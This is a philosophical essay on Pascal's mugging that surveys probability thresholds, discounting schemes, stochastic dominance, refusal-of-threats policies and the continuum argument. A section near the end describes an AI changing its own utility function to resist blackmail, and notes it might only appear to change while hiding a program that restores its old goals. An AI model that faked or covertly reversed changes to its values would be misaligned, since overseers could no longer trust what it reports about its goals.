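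In *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, MattAlexander (2025) asked readers of the forum LessWrong for principled thresholds. He listed nine approaches and found drawbacks in each, including one he called "vibes", for which he guessed a threshold of 10 per cent. A commenter suggested using the Kelly criterion to limit the stake instead. Under this rule, gamblers who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible bet a fraction *p* − (1 − *p*)/*k* of it when a bet pays *k* times the stake with probability *p*. That fraction is never more than *p*, so Pascal would risk at most 10⁻¹⁶ of what he owns, whatever the mugger promised.

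The Kelly criterion does much worse against threats, as another commenter pointed out. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Suppose a mugger demands 90 per cent of Pascal's wealth and threatens to leave him with one part in a googolplex of it if he refuses. Paying lowers the logarithm by 2.3. If the threat has a one in a trillion chance of being real, refusing lowers the expected logarithm by 10⁻¹² × 2.3 × 10¹⁰⁰, or 2.3 × 10⁸⁸, so Pascal pays if he follows the criterion.

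### Dividing an outcome

Whether a probability falls below the threshold can depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. In an example from the comments on Sotala's post, an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. A person who considered each risk separately could ignore them all. But if the risks are independent, her chance of getting at least one of the diseases is about 63 per cent. Her decision about what to eat shouldn't depend on whether a medical textbook classifies them as a million diseases or as one.

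Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, shows that a rule that ignores every improbable outcome can also fail to recommend a plainly good offer. A machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and some huge *N*, and the player receives that many dollars. If *N* is 10¹⁶, each number has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, below even Monton's threshold. The player can lose at most a dollar and can expect to win about 5 quadrillion, but the rule leaves her with no outcomes to consider. Pruss therefore thinks the rule needs amending.

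Kosonen compares several ways of discounting small probabilities. Under naive discounting, one assumes that no outcome with a probability below the threshold will happen and maximises expected utility over the rest, so it fails in Pruss's game. Under state discounting, one ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, but every state is improbable if it is described in enough detail. Treating outcomes with equal utility as one outcome would help with the diseases if they were all equally bad, but not if each took away a slightly different number of happy days. It would not help in Pruss's game either, because every prize is different.

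Tail discounting avoids the difficulty by ranking all of an act's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small slice of probability at each end. In Pruss's game, this removes only a few of the lowest and highest prizes. In the mugging, the 10⁻¹⁶ chance of happy days falls in the top slice, so Pascal keeps his wallet. Dividing the reward into smaller possibilities doesn't change this, because he counts them together.

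### Risks that add up

Repetition causes trouble even if Pascal describes each choice correctly. With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, he may ignore a risk of 10⁻¹⁰. But if he takes it 10¹⁰ times, his chance of suffering the harm at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^(10¹⁰) ≈ 1 − 1/e,

or about 63 per cent. Nobody does anything dangerous ten billion times, but ten billion people can each do it once.

In one of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and many defence systems could each try to stop it. Suppose there are ten billion systems, each with an independent 10⁻¹⁰ chance of success. If all the operators try, the Earth has a 63 per cent chance of survival. If they all save themselves a little effort by ignoring their own small chance of success, the Earth has no chance of survival.

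A natural reply is to judge the whole series of choices instead of each choice alone. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to seat belts. The chance of dying in a crash on one 500-mile drive is tiny, but the lifetime chance is about 1 in 100, and a driver can adopt a policy of wearing a seat belt because of that total. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking both ways adds about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who crossed this way once a day for 60 years would have about a 16 per cent chance of being seriously injured as a result.

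This reply makes sense for one person's habits, but in the asteroid case it makes an operator's choice depend on how many other operators there are. If hers were the only defence system, she could ignore its chance of success, but if there were ten billion others, she should try. Kosonen points out that this holds even when the other operators are far away, their chances are independent of hers and she can't influence them.

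Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect uncertainty about what the world is like. Each road crossing brings a new chance of an accident, so the risk adds up over many crossings. The mugger's offers don't add up this way, because they all depend on whether he has magical powers, and if he lacks them he will fail every time. Pascal's credence in the powers is 10⁻¹⁵, so his credence that at least one of the promises will come true can never exceed that, however many he hears.

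That is a comfortable margin for a threshold of 10⁻⁹, but not for Monton's. Suppose a mugger with powers would have a one-in-ten chance of keeping each night's promise, independently of the other nights. Over seven nights, Pascal's credence that he would keep at least one is 10⁻¹⁵ × (1 − 0.9⁷), or about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. This is just above Monton's threshold, so if Pascal judges the seven offers as one policy, he should hand over a wallet every night.

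### Dominance and cycles

Yoaav Isaacs (2016) argues that rational agents can't neglect any probabilities. One reason is that those who do will take terrible risks for trivial rewards. If Pascal ignored chances below 10⁻⁹, he would accept a lollipop in return for a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that everyone on Earth dies. He would also see no difference between a free lottery ticket with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of a prize and no ticket at all. This violates dominance, the principle that one act is better than another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some.

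Pascal could answer the second complaint by using ignored outcomes to break ties. He would then take the free ticket, because it is better than nothing. Kosonen calls this lexical discounting and says that it still violates dominance in more complicated cases. For example, suppose ticket A gives 1 util if a coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. Ticket B also gives 1 on heads, but on tails it gives one of ten billion equally likely amounts, all different, between 10 and 11. B is never worse than A, and on tails it is almost always better. But each of B's amounts on tails has a probability of only 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so Pascal ignores them all and values B at 1 util and A at 5.5. He therefore prefers A, and the tie-breaking rule doesn't help because the two values aren't tied.

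He would rank these tickets correctly if he used tail discounting with a tie-breaker. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, objects that any procedure for deciding which small chances to ignore leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences.

Both results can arise in a mugging. Suppose Pascal already has an even chance of 10¹⁸ happy days from another source, and the mugger offers to raise that chance by 10⁻¹⁶. Tail discounting removes the same small probabilities at the extremes whether or not he pays, and the increase falls in the middle, where it counts in full. Paying is again worth 99 utils, so tail discounting doesn't protect Pascal from a mugger who offers to raise his chance of a prize he might win anyway.

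Pascal could instead ignore any difference of less than 10⁻⁹ between two acts' probabilities of producing an outcome. He would then refuse to give up 1 util to raise his chance of 10¹⁸ days from zero to 10⁻¹⁰, or from 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and so on through ten billion steps. But he would accept all the steps together, because giving up 10¹⁰ utils would make a far more valuable prize certain. His preferences therefore form a cycle, since he prefers each position to the next but the last to the first. Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help, because it brings back either the fanatical verdicts or the cycles.

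A defender of discounting can say that this cycle is hardly a practical danger, since a swindler would need to arrange ten billion trades to exploit it. Barrett also notes that agents who don't ignore small chances have problems of their own. On modest assumptions, they must prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good, and so spend their lives looking for slight differences in that chance. These replies make discounting more tolerable, but the preferences it produces are still incoherent.

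### Improbable or outlandish

A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that the source of a probability matters, not its size. If good astronomical models gave a new tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing human extinction, the commenter would accept the resulting expected value. The commenter sees the mugger's odds as different because Pascal more or less made them up.

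Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, develops a similar distinction with two cases. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for Kaczmarek's pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release it in return for the pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people would do the same. But he stipulates that the two offers have equal expected value, and the probability is tiny in both, so a probability threshold doesn't explain the difference.

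He explains that snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but would fit what he believes about the world, while an interdimensional spell would force him to abandon those beliefs. He first considers measuring how much an event would change his model of the world, and ignoring events that would change it too much. Ten heads in a row are unlikely but would require no change to the model.

Ignoring far-fetched outcomes goes wrong when someone is unsure which model is correct. Suppose he thinks two theories of quantum gravity are equally likely, and a device in his garage will destroy the world if the first is true and do nothing if the second is. The disaster is far-fetched on the second theory. If he averages how far-fetched it is across both theories, it might seem remote enough to ignore, even though he thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of happening.

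In another of his examples, each of three possible events is favoured by a different model. He gives a credence of 0.49 to each of the two models that favour events at opposite ends of a scale, and 0.02 to the model that favours the event in the middle. The outer events have an average distance of 102.49, and the middle one about 98. With a cutoff of 100, he could ignore both outer events and bet everything on the middle one, although he has little confidence in the only model that favours it.

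Kaczmarek therefore uses probability again, but applies it to models instead of events. He proposes that an outlandish event happens only in models that together receive a tiny share of his credence. He adds that he might never have given them any credence if practical rationality hadn't demanded it. An agent may ignore outlandish outcomes, but must count unlikely events that fit models she takes seriously. Kaczmarek can treat paying the mugger as a certain loss of pocket change, but he has to work out whether the warlord's offer is worth accepting.

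This handles the earlier problems well. Car crashes and diseases fit Pascal's ordinary picture of the world, so he counts them in full, whether he faces them once or ten billion times. Dividing an outlandish outcome into parts doesn't change how much credence the models that support it get. And if the sky opens, he has reason to take models with magic in them seriously, so the promise is no longer outlandish. But the limit on how much credence those models may have together is still a threshold, and Kaczmarek does not say where it lies.

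He also admits that his principle doesn't prevent all exploitation, since the warlord might be lying and could dump the medicine in the sea whatever the weather. But the principle does stop the mugger from making up for an implausible story by promising more. As the promise grows, the mugger must eventually claim something that no individual could do in the world as Pascal understands it.

Suppose the mugger instead says that he has a stolen virus that will kill everyone on Earth unless he gets the wallet. Nothing in this threat requires magic, so Kaczmarek's principle doesn't allow Pascal to ignore it. If Pascal counts the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ happy days that all these people have ahead of them, and thinks paying would reduce the probability of the disaster by 10⁻¹², he should expect to save 160 utils.

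Another problem is that the principle permits agents to ignore outlandish outcomes but does not require them to. Suppose someone can choose between two equally unlikely magical bets, and the first offers twice the reward. She could ignore the first reward but count the second, and so choose the worse bet. Kaczmarek notes that requiring her to ignore both rewards would prevent this, but he leans towards letting people take a chance on the fantastic. Even under that requirement, if both bets were free, she would value them equally at nothing and would again need a tie-breaker to choose the better one.

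Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes a related criterion based on whether an event would be normal. An event can be improbable without being abnormal. A given ticket is very unlikely to win a large lottery, but some ticket has to win, so its winning would not be abnormal. Snow in Los Angeles is a harder case, because it is abnormal for the city but would not overturn anyone's view of the world. As Kaczmarek reads him, Smith would allow people to ignore the chance of saving the children in Moonshot. Kaczmarek counts this as a difference between their accounts, and suspects that his own works better when there is uncertainty about what is normal.

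Pascal might say more simply that he knows the mugger won't deliver, and that he may leave out whatever he knows to be false. Kosonen shows that this leads to another money pump. Suppose Pascal holds a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for at least five correct numbers. If he gets five, he can exchange it for a ticket that pays a great prize for all seven. Today he knows that he won't get all seven, so he thinks the second ticket is worthless. But after getting five he would no longer know this, and would make the exchange. He would therefore pay now to prevent the exchange, even though he could later refuse it for free.

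### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives up the requirement to maximise expected utility, so he does not need to decide which outcomes to ignore. He requires only that an agent reject stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

Suppose ticket A yields 3 utils if a coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, while ticket B yields nothing on heads and 3 on tails. The table shows the probability that each ticket, and each of Pascal's choices, yields at least a given amount.

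| Value reached | Ticket A | Ticket B | Keep the wallet | Pay for 10¹⁸ days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 util | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| At least 2 utils | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| At least 3 utils | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| At least 10¹⁸ utils | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Ticket A dominates ticket B, even though B pays more on tails. Neither of Pascal's choices dominates the other, because keeping the wallet gives him a better chance of at least 1 util and paying gives him a better chance of more. The requirement therefore lets him do either. This sounds right for the mugging, but the requirement alone is far too weak, because it would also let him keep one happy day rather than take a coin toss for a million.

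Tarsney's solution evaluates each choice together with the value that exists regardless of it. An agent who cares about the total value in the world is uncertain how large this background amount, *b*, is. If Pascal keeps his wallet, which is worth 1, the total is *b* + 1. If he pays, the total is *b* + *v* with probability *p*, where *v* is the value of the prize, and *b* otherwise.

Now choose any level *t* that the total might reach. Keeping the wallet makes the difference if *b* falls short of *t* by no more than 1, and winning the prize makes the difference if *b* falls short by no more than *v*. So paying dominates if, for every *t*,

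*p* × P(*b* falls short of *t* by no more than *v*) ≥ P(*b* falls short of *t* by no more than 1),

and the left side is greater for some *t*.

Suppose Pascal's uncertainty about *b* follows a curve with a peak in the middle that falls by a factor of e for every *s* utils on either side. The condition is hardest to meet at levels below the peak, where it becomes

*p* ≥ (1 − e^(−1/*s*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−*v*/*s*)).

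With no background uncertainty, Pascal may refuse an ordinary good gamble, such as an even chance of 4 happy days instead of 1 for certain. But he must accept this gamble once *s* is more than about 1.64 utils, because the background uncertainty blurs the difference between getting 1 util and getting nothing.

The mugger can make *v* as large as he likes, but this only brings the second bracket closer to 1. Pascal has to pay only if his credence *p* is at least 1 − e^(−1/*s*), which is roughly 1/*s*. If *s* is 10⁹, he never has to pay for a promise whose probability he puts below one in a billion. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, he may refuse whether the mugger offers 10¹⁸ days, 10²² days or 3↑↑↑↑3 days.

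This threshold varies between choices, because the lowest credence that can make a gamble compulsory rises with what the agent has to give up. Taking a five-minute precaution means giving up only about 0.0035 utils. When *s* is 10⁹, the precaution is compulsory if it prevents a one-in-a-million chance that someone will lose 20,000 happy days, since any probability above about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ would be enough. MattAlexander reports that Tarsney has suggested a figure of around one in a billion for practical purposes.

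Tarsney's result requires that agents have precise probabilities, that the background is independent of their choice and its result, and that the value of an act adds to the background. The background curve also needs heavy enough tails, meaning that extreme values can't become improbable too quickly. With a bell curve, even the coin toss for a million days never becomes compulsory, however wide the curve is. If *b* falls short of a level far below the curve's centre, it almost certainly does so by less than 1 util. A certain util is then almost always enough to make up the shortfall, so a gamble that might fail can't match it, however large the prize.

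Tarsney, who argues elsewhere against anti-fanaticism, wants to show only that taking an extreme long shot is optional. MattAlexander objects that this gives Pascal no guidance about whether to take it. The argument doesn't apply to people who care only about the difference they make, not about the total, because the part of the total they can't affect is irrelevant to them.

Wide background uncertainty can also make paying compulsory. Nobody knows how much happiness exists in the universe. If Pascal is so uncertain about the total that *s* is 10¹⁸, he must accept Bostrom's original offer at any credence above about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. His credence is 10⁻¹⁶, so he must hand over his wallet. He might have been free to refuse before an astronomer persuaded him that distant galaxies could be full of life. Tarsney accepts that background uncertainty can change what an agent is rationally required to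 do, but concedes that this seems implausible at first.

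## Refusing threats as a standing policy

Most of the replies so far judge tonight's payment by itself. Pascal could instead reject premise 6 and ask what happens to people who make a habit of paying. Russell's Pascal also plans for future muggers, but mainly to allow for errors in his own credences, whereas this reply concerns how his policy affects what muggers do. Yudkowsky touched on this effect when he wondered whether he had an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments "anyone could make". The mugger's argument is one, since it takes no weapon, evidence or preparation, and if it works once, any stranger can use it again.

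### What happens to a known payer

If Pascal pays and others hear about it, muggers who would have ignored him will have a reason to seek him out. Nearly all of them will be frauds, because the story is easy to make up. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that if remote threats governed his decisions, anyone could control him with "a few unfounded assertions involving big enough numbers". In another comment, a reader asked why even a genuine mugger would stop at five dollars, when he could exaggerate his powers tenfold and ask for ten.

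If Pascal owns the equivalent of a thousand wallets and gives one to a new mugger every day, he will be penniless in under three years. If each mugger has an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one of them is comes to about 10⁻¹³. Much the same applies to Bostrom's offer, according to a comment under *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, because Pascal is far more likely to lose everything to charlatans and starve than to meet an honest mugger first.

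Branwen calls an agent that muggers can exploit in this way a "money pump" and reports that people generally consider such an agent irrational. But the trades in a strict money pump guarantee a loss, while Pascal's payments don't. If every mugger promised 10¹⁸ happy days, Pascal has given up 1,000 utils for an expected 100,000. An agent that gives tiny probabilities their full weight will consider this a good trade, even though it will almost certainly end up poor. The prospect of ruin gives it a reason to refuse only if the money could do at least as much good elsewhere.

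### One wallet and many muggers

Pascal's money might do more good if he gave it to another mugger. Suppose he has only one wallet and expects to meet a thousand muggers, who all promise the same prize and each have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being genuine. If he pays the first, he has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of having paid a genuine one. Suppose also that a genuine mugger would, if asked, perform a feat that an impostor has only a one-in-a-billion chance of performing. If Pascal pays only a mugger who performs the feat, his chance of paying a genuine one rises to almost 10⁻¹³, because he no longer has to guess which of the thousand it is. Waiting is therefore about a thousand times better than paying the first mugger, whatever the prize. He will also probably keep his wallet, since the chance that any impostor performs the feat is only about one in a million.

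Hiller and Hasan also appealed to other muggers, but theirs were imaginary benefactors who would reward refusal, and those rewards had to balance the reward for paying. The argument here concerns muggers who compete for the same wallet, and it does not require an exact balance.

This is a reason to wait for evidence, though, and it has limits. A mugger can persuade Pascal to pay at once by promising more than a thousand times what he expects the others to promise. If Pascal can refill his wallet every morning, paying one mugger doesn't leave him with less for the next.

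### A model in which the stake drops out

In the threat version, Pascal's reputation may also affect how often he receives a genuine threat, meaning one from somebody who is able to carry it out. Suppose that in any year a genuine threat of harm *H* reaches a known payer with probability 10⁻¹⁶. It reaches a known refuser with probability only 10⁻²⁰, because people who want money seldom waste their time on someone who won't hand it over. Suppose also that the threatener does the harm with probability 0.001 if the victim pays and 0.5 if the victim refuses. These figures are only illustrative. The expected harm each year is

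10⁻¹⁶ × 0.001 × *H* = 10⁻¹⁹*H* for a known payer, and

10⁻²⁰ × 0.5 × *H* = 5 × 10⁻²¹*H* for a known refuser.

Someone who refuses expects a twentieth as much harm as someone who pays, and also keeps his money. Since *H* multiplies both figures, refusing is the better policy whether the mugger threatens one person or 3↑↑↑↑3, and its advantage grows with the number threatened.

Once someone has made a threat, refusing makes the harm 500 times as likely as paying does. Refusing is therefore better at every stake only if a reputation for refusing makes genuine threats at least 500 times rarer. In the example, it makes them 10,000 times rarer. The table shows the results for other figures, assuming that someone known to pay loses 1 util a year to muggers.

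| Yearly chance that a genuine threat reaches a known refuser | Refuser's expected harm | Payer's expected harm | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²¹*H* | 10⁻¹⁹*H* | Refusing, for every *H* |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁹*H* | 10⁻¹⁹*H* | Refusing, because it saves the money |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸*H* | 10⁻¹⁹*H* | Paying, once *H* is above about 2 × 10¹⁷ utils |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷*H* | 10⁻¹⁹*H* | Paying, once *H* is above about 2 × 10¹⁶ utils |

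Pascal doesn't need to know these probabilities exactly, because his choice is the same whether refusing makes threats 600 or 10,000 times rarer. But if refusing makes them only ten times rarer, as in the third row, paying is again the better choice when *H* is large enough.

The result also depends on payers sometimes suffering the harm anyway, and the less often they do, the harder it is to justify refusing. If the threatener harmed only one payer in a million, refusing would have to make threats 500,000 times rarer. If he never harmed anyone who paid, a payer's expected harm would be zero, and refusing could match that only by preventing genuine threats altogether.

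*Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models the bargaining between a victim and an attacker who has locked the victim's files, and it also separates these two sides of an extortionist's reputation. One parameter represents how far the victim trusts the attacker, which corresponds roughly to how rarely the mugger does harm after being paid. Another represents how credible the threat is, which corresponds roughly to how often he does harm after a refusal.

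### Threateners who don't care about the policy

A policy of refusing threats can prevent them only if the threatener can observe or predict the policy and wants something he can get only from people who give in. Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking for the American research organisation RAND since the 1970s, gives three reasons why the American government's refusal to make concessions might not deter kidnappers in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). They may not know about the policy, believe it, or care about it. Kidnappers who want publicity, for example, can get it without a ransom.

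A policy of refusing can deter an ordinary fraud, because he wants Pascal's money. But he can't carry out his threat, so deterring him only saves Pascal the money. Someone who could simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people might be able to predict Pascal's choice perfectly, but it is hard to see why he would want five dollars. If he makes the threat anyway, he may be testing Pascal or amusing himself, and a reputation for refusing might not deter him.

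Suppose that some genuine threateners approach payers and refusers equally often. If these threateners make more than 1 in 500 of the genuine threats that reach payers, then refusers face a yearly chance of more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of receiving a genuine threat, and paying is the better policy once *H* is large enough. This is a serious weakness of refusing, because refusing works best against impostors and may hardly affect the few people who could do the harm.

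If a mugger intends to do the harm whether or not Pascal pays, paying gains nothing, and Pascal should refuse under the earlier rule for threats. The difficult case is a mugger who makes threats for their own sake, whatever Pascal's reputation, but is much more likely to do the harm if Pascal refuses, because Pascal then has no protection under the model.

### Keeping to the policy

Pascal also has to keep refusing when a threat comes despite his reputation. Suppose a mugger threatens him with a harm of 10²⁰ utils, and Pascal gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁸ to the threat being genuine. Refusing now has an expected cost of

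0.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 10²⁰ = 50 utils,

while paying costs 0.1 utils in expected harm plus 1 for the wallet. If nobody will learn what he does, refusing tonight has no effect on future threats. So if he chooses afresh, he pays. But a mugger who could predict this would not have regarded him as a refuser in the first place.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will have reason to abandon it when the time comes to act. Commitment means doing something beforehand that removes the option of abandoning the plan or makes abandoning it worse than following it. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government would want to commit itself to never negotiating with terrorists.

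*Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) models a government that has pledged not to concede to hostage takers. The government first decides how much to spend on making attacks fail, and the terrorists then take hostages if they expect to gain from it. The government doesn't know in advance how much harm a refusal will do, and it may regret its pledge if the terrorists capture someone important enough. The pledge is sure to work only if the terrorists believe it, both sides have complete information, terrorists gain nothing except through concessions, and the government spends enough to prevent successful kidnappings. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. They mention that the Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and that Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren terrorists had seized at Maalot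 in 1974.

Sandler and Arce suggest that a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment could stop a government from breaking its pledge. Punishment works less well for Pascal, because the mugger can always make a threat large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. Suppose Pascal has arranged to forfeit his 20,000 happy days if he ever pays. If the mugger threatens 10²³ utils of harm, paying reduces the expected harm by 49,900 utils, which is more than the penalty and the wallet together. Pascal would do better to make payment impossible, for instance by leaving his wallet at home.

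Some decision theorists think a rational agent needs no such device. They compare the problem to that of a hitchhiker stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue him only if she can tell that he will pay her once they reach town, but by then he will no longer need her help. These theorists think he should pay anyway, because he gets rescued only if he is the kind of person who pays, and that Pascal should refuse threats for a similar reason. This would explain how Pascal could rationally keep to a policy of refusing, but it doesn't show that refusing is the best policy. With the figures in the last two rows of the table, an agent choosing between policies should choose to pay when the stake is large.

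Pascal must also decide whether to make an exception for strong evidence. Paying only muggers who prove their powers would keep frauds away, but it would show muggers with real powers how to get the money. If he makes no exception, he may deter more of them, but he will have to refuse even a man who can almost certainly kill any number of people. Pascal can believe this man and still refuse because he thinks that paying would encourage more threats, so he doesn't need to dogmatically give the threat zero credence. But if he is wrong about the effect of paying, his refusal could lead to an enormous number of deaths.

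### Evidence from ransom policies

Research on kidnapping gives some idea of how strongly real threateners respond to policy. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries that made concessions at different rates. They estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013.

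Jenkins is less sure that refusing deters anyone. In the database he uses, terrorists kidnapped 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, more than any other nationality. British citizens came second, and Britain also refuses to make concessions. French and German citizens were kidnapped less often, although observers presume their governments regularly pay. Jenkins warns that these totals also reflect how many of each country's citizens are abroad and how hostile kidnappers are to its foreign policy. He thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them prevents it. He also cites a finding that jihadist groups were nearly four times as likely to murder American hostages as other Western hostages, though hostility to the United States may explain part of the difference.

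None of these studies measured threats like the mugger's, and governments have other reasons to refuse ransoms, such as keeping money from terrorists. On Brandt and colleagues' largest estimate, payers would receive 1.87 times as many threats as refusers, so refusing would reduce the expected harm only if it made the threatener less than 1.87 times as likely to act. The evidence supports the claim that paying attracts threats, but it gives Pascal no reason to assume that refusing makes them 500 times rarer.

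Victims can also deter extortion by reducing the harm an extortionist can threaten. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) describes earlier research that applied Lapan and Sandler's model to ransomware, and reports that coordinated investment in backups can deter attackers. A company with good backups loses less by refusing to pay. Pascal has no similar way to protect people in a simulation he can't reach.

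### Offers and disguised threats

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes that an agent commit to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. Its author thinks this policy eliminates Yudkowsky's version of the mugging but not Bostrom's. Bostrom's mugger is hurrying to an appointment, so if Pascal refused him, the mugger would presumably leave.

A reputation for refusing offers would still keep frauds away, but it would also keep away anyone with a genuine prize. Suppose a genuine offer of *V* happy days reaches a known payer with probability 10⁻¹⁶ a year, and the person making it keeps his word half the time. Suppose too that a thousand frauds a year each take a wallet. The policy of paying is then worth

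5 × 10⁻¹⁷ × *V* − 1,000 utils

a year, which is positive once *V* is above 2 × 10¹⁹ days. More frauds would raise the prize needed to make paying worthwhile, but a mugger can always offer a larger prize. Since accepting offers brings no extra harm that grows with *V*, the stake doesn't drop out as it did for threats.

If Pascal refuses only threats, a mugger can turn his threat into an offer by claiming that someone else is about to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people and offering to rescue them for five dollars. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that threats and offers are also hard to tell apart in ordinary bargaining. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. Someone who insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who insists on $50 seems reasonable, as does a barista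 who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

A very broad policy would also rule out some payments that seem right. Someone who never deals with people who hold lives to ransom would have to reject the warlord's offer to release the children's medicine in Kaczmarek's Moonshot, which Kaczmarek thinks any minimally considerate person would accept.

### An AI that makes itself immune

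Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that would calculate expected utility literally and could not dismiss the mugger as a person would. He argued that an AI consists of its code, rather than receiving it as instructions and checking whether they are sensible, as a human servant would. If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives could outweigh the fate of the Earth in its calculations. Other people could then repeat the trick.

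Miller and colleagues suggest that an advanced AI might protect itself by changing its utility function. In their example, someone threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless an AI that cares only about making paperclips gives him a few resources. Even a credence of 10⁻¹² in the threat could make the AI give in. The AI could avoid this by publicly changing its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would count as very bad. Blackmailers who believed it had made the change would probably leave it alone.

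They think an AI would usually make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can observe at least part of its utility function. An AI might let others observe its utility function by showing them its code or by letting a trusted program inspect it. But other agents would have reason to suspect a trick, since the AI would benefit most from appearing to change without really changing. It might, for instance, hide a program that later restores its old utility function.

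Even a genuine change might not make the AI immune to every threat. Suppose it gives itself a penalty of 10³⁰ utils for yielding to a threat. If its credence that a threat is real is 10⁻¹⁶, and the chances of harm are the same as before, it will still give in once the threatened harm exceeds about 2 × 10⁴⁶ utils. To resist threats of any size, it would need a penalty that grew with the threat, or a utility function that limited how much any threatened harm could count.

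The AI also has to use its old utility function to decide whether to make the change. If it thinks that more than 1 in 500 genuine threateners would ignore a policy of refusal, it will calculate, given the model's other figures, that it should remain a payer when the stakes are large. A mugger who reaches the AI before the change can also threaten to do the harm if it tries to make itself immune.

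## The argument that a large enough stake should win

The replies so far are attempts to explain why Pascal is right to want to keep his wallet. The mugger can answer that he isn't right, because a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than a sure good. He can argue for this without asking Pascal to multiply probabilities by values.

Suppose Pascal is certain to live another 20,000 happy days. The mugger offers to multiply that number by a thousand in exchange for a 1 per cent chance that Pascal dies tonight. Pascal would then have a 99 per cent chance of 20 million happy days, which looks like a good bargain. The mugger keeps offering the same terms.

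| Trades made | Chance of the prize | Happy days in the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 0.9801 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 69 | about 0.5 | 2 × 10²¹¹ |
| 459 | about 0.01 | 2 × 10¹³⁸¹ |
| 3,666 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹¹⁰⁰² |

If each trade is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last gamble is better than the certainty Pascal started with. Philosophers call this a continuum argument. An agent who maximised expected utility would accept a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of anything above 2 × 10²⁰ days, and the final prize is far larger than that. But the continuum argument doesn't assume that Pascal maximises expected utility, so he can't answer it just by giving up that rule.

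### Fanatical, timid or intransitive

In Beckstead and Thomas's version, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1 per cent less likely to work. After 50,000 such trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good gambles are must be fanatical, timid or intransitive. A theory is timid if it denies that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight enough drop in its probability. If a theory isn't timid, a finite series of gambles, each better than the last, leads from a sure good to a larger prize with any probability above zero, however small. If "better than" is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure good, which is fanaticism. A theory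 that finds the safer and riskier options incomparable also counts as timid, because it denies that the riskier one is better.

If Pascal's utility is bounded at 10¹² utils, as before, he makes three of the mugger's trades and refuses the fourth, because the prize is already worth almost as much as any prize can be. If he instead ignores chances below 10⁻⁹, he makes 2,061 trades and refuses the next, whatever it offers. Both policies are timid. If he ignores *differences* of less than 10⁻⁹ between two acts' probabilities, his preferences are no longer transitive.

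The other reasons for refusing are compatible with the continuum argument. Pascal can accept that a known 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a vast enough prize is better than his wallet, and still deny that the mugger offers him one. His credence that the mugger will deliver may fall as the promised prize grows, or refusing may give him an equal chance of an equal prize. He may also judge his policy towards threats rather than the single payment.

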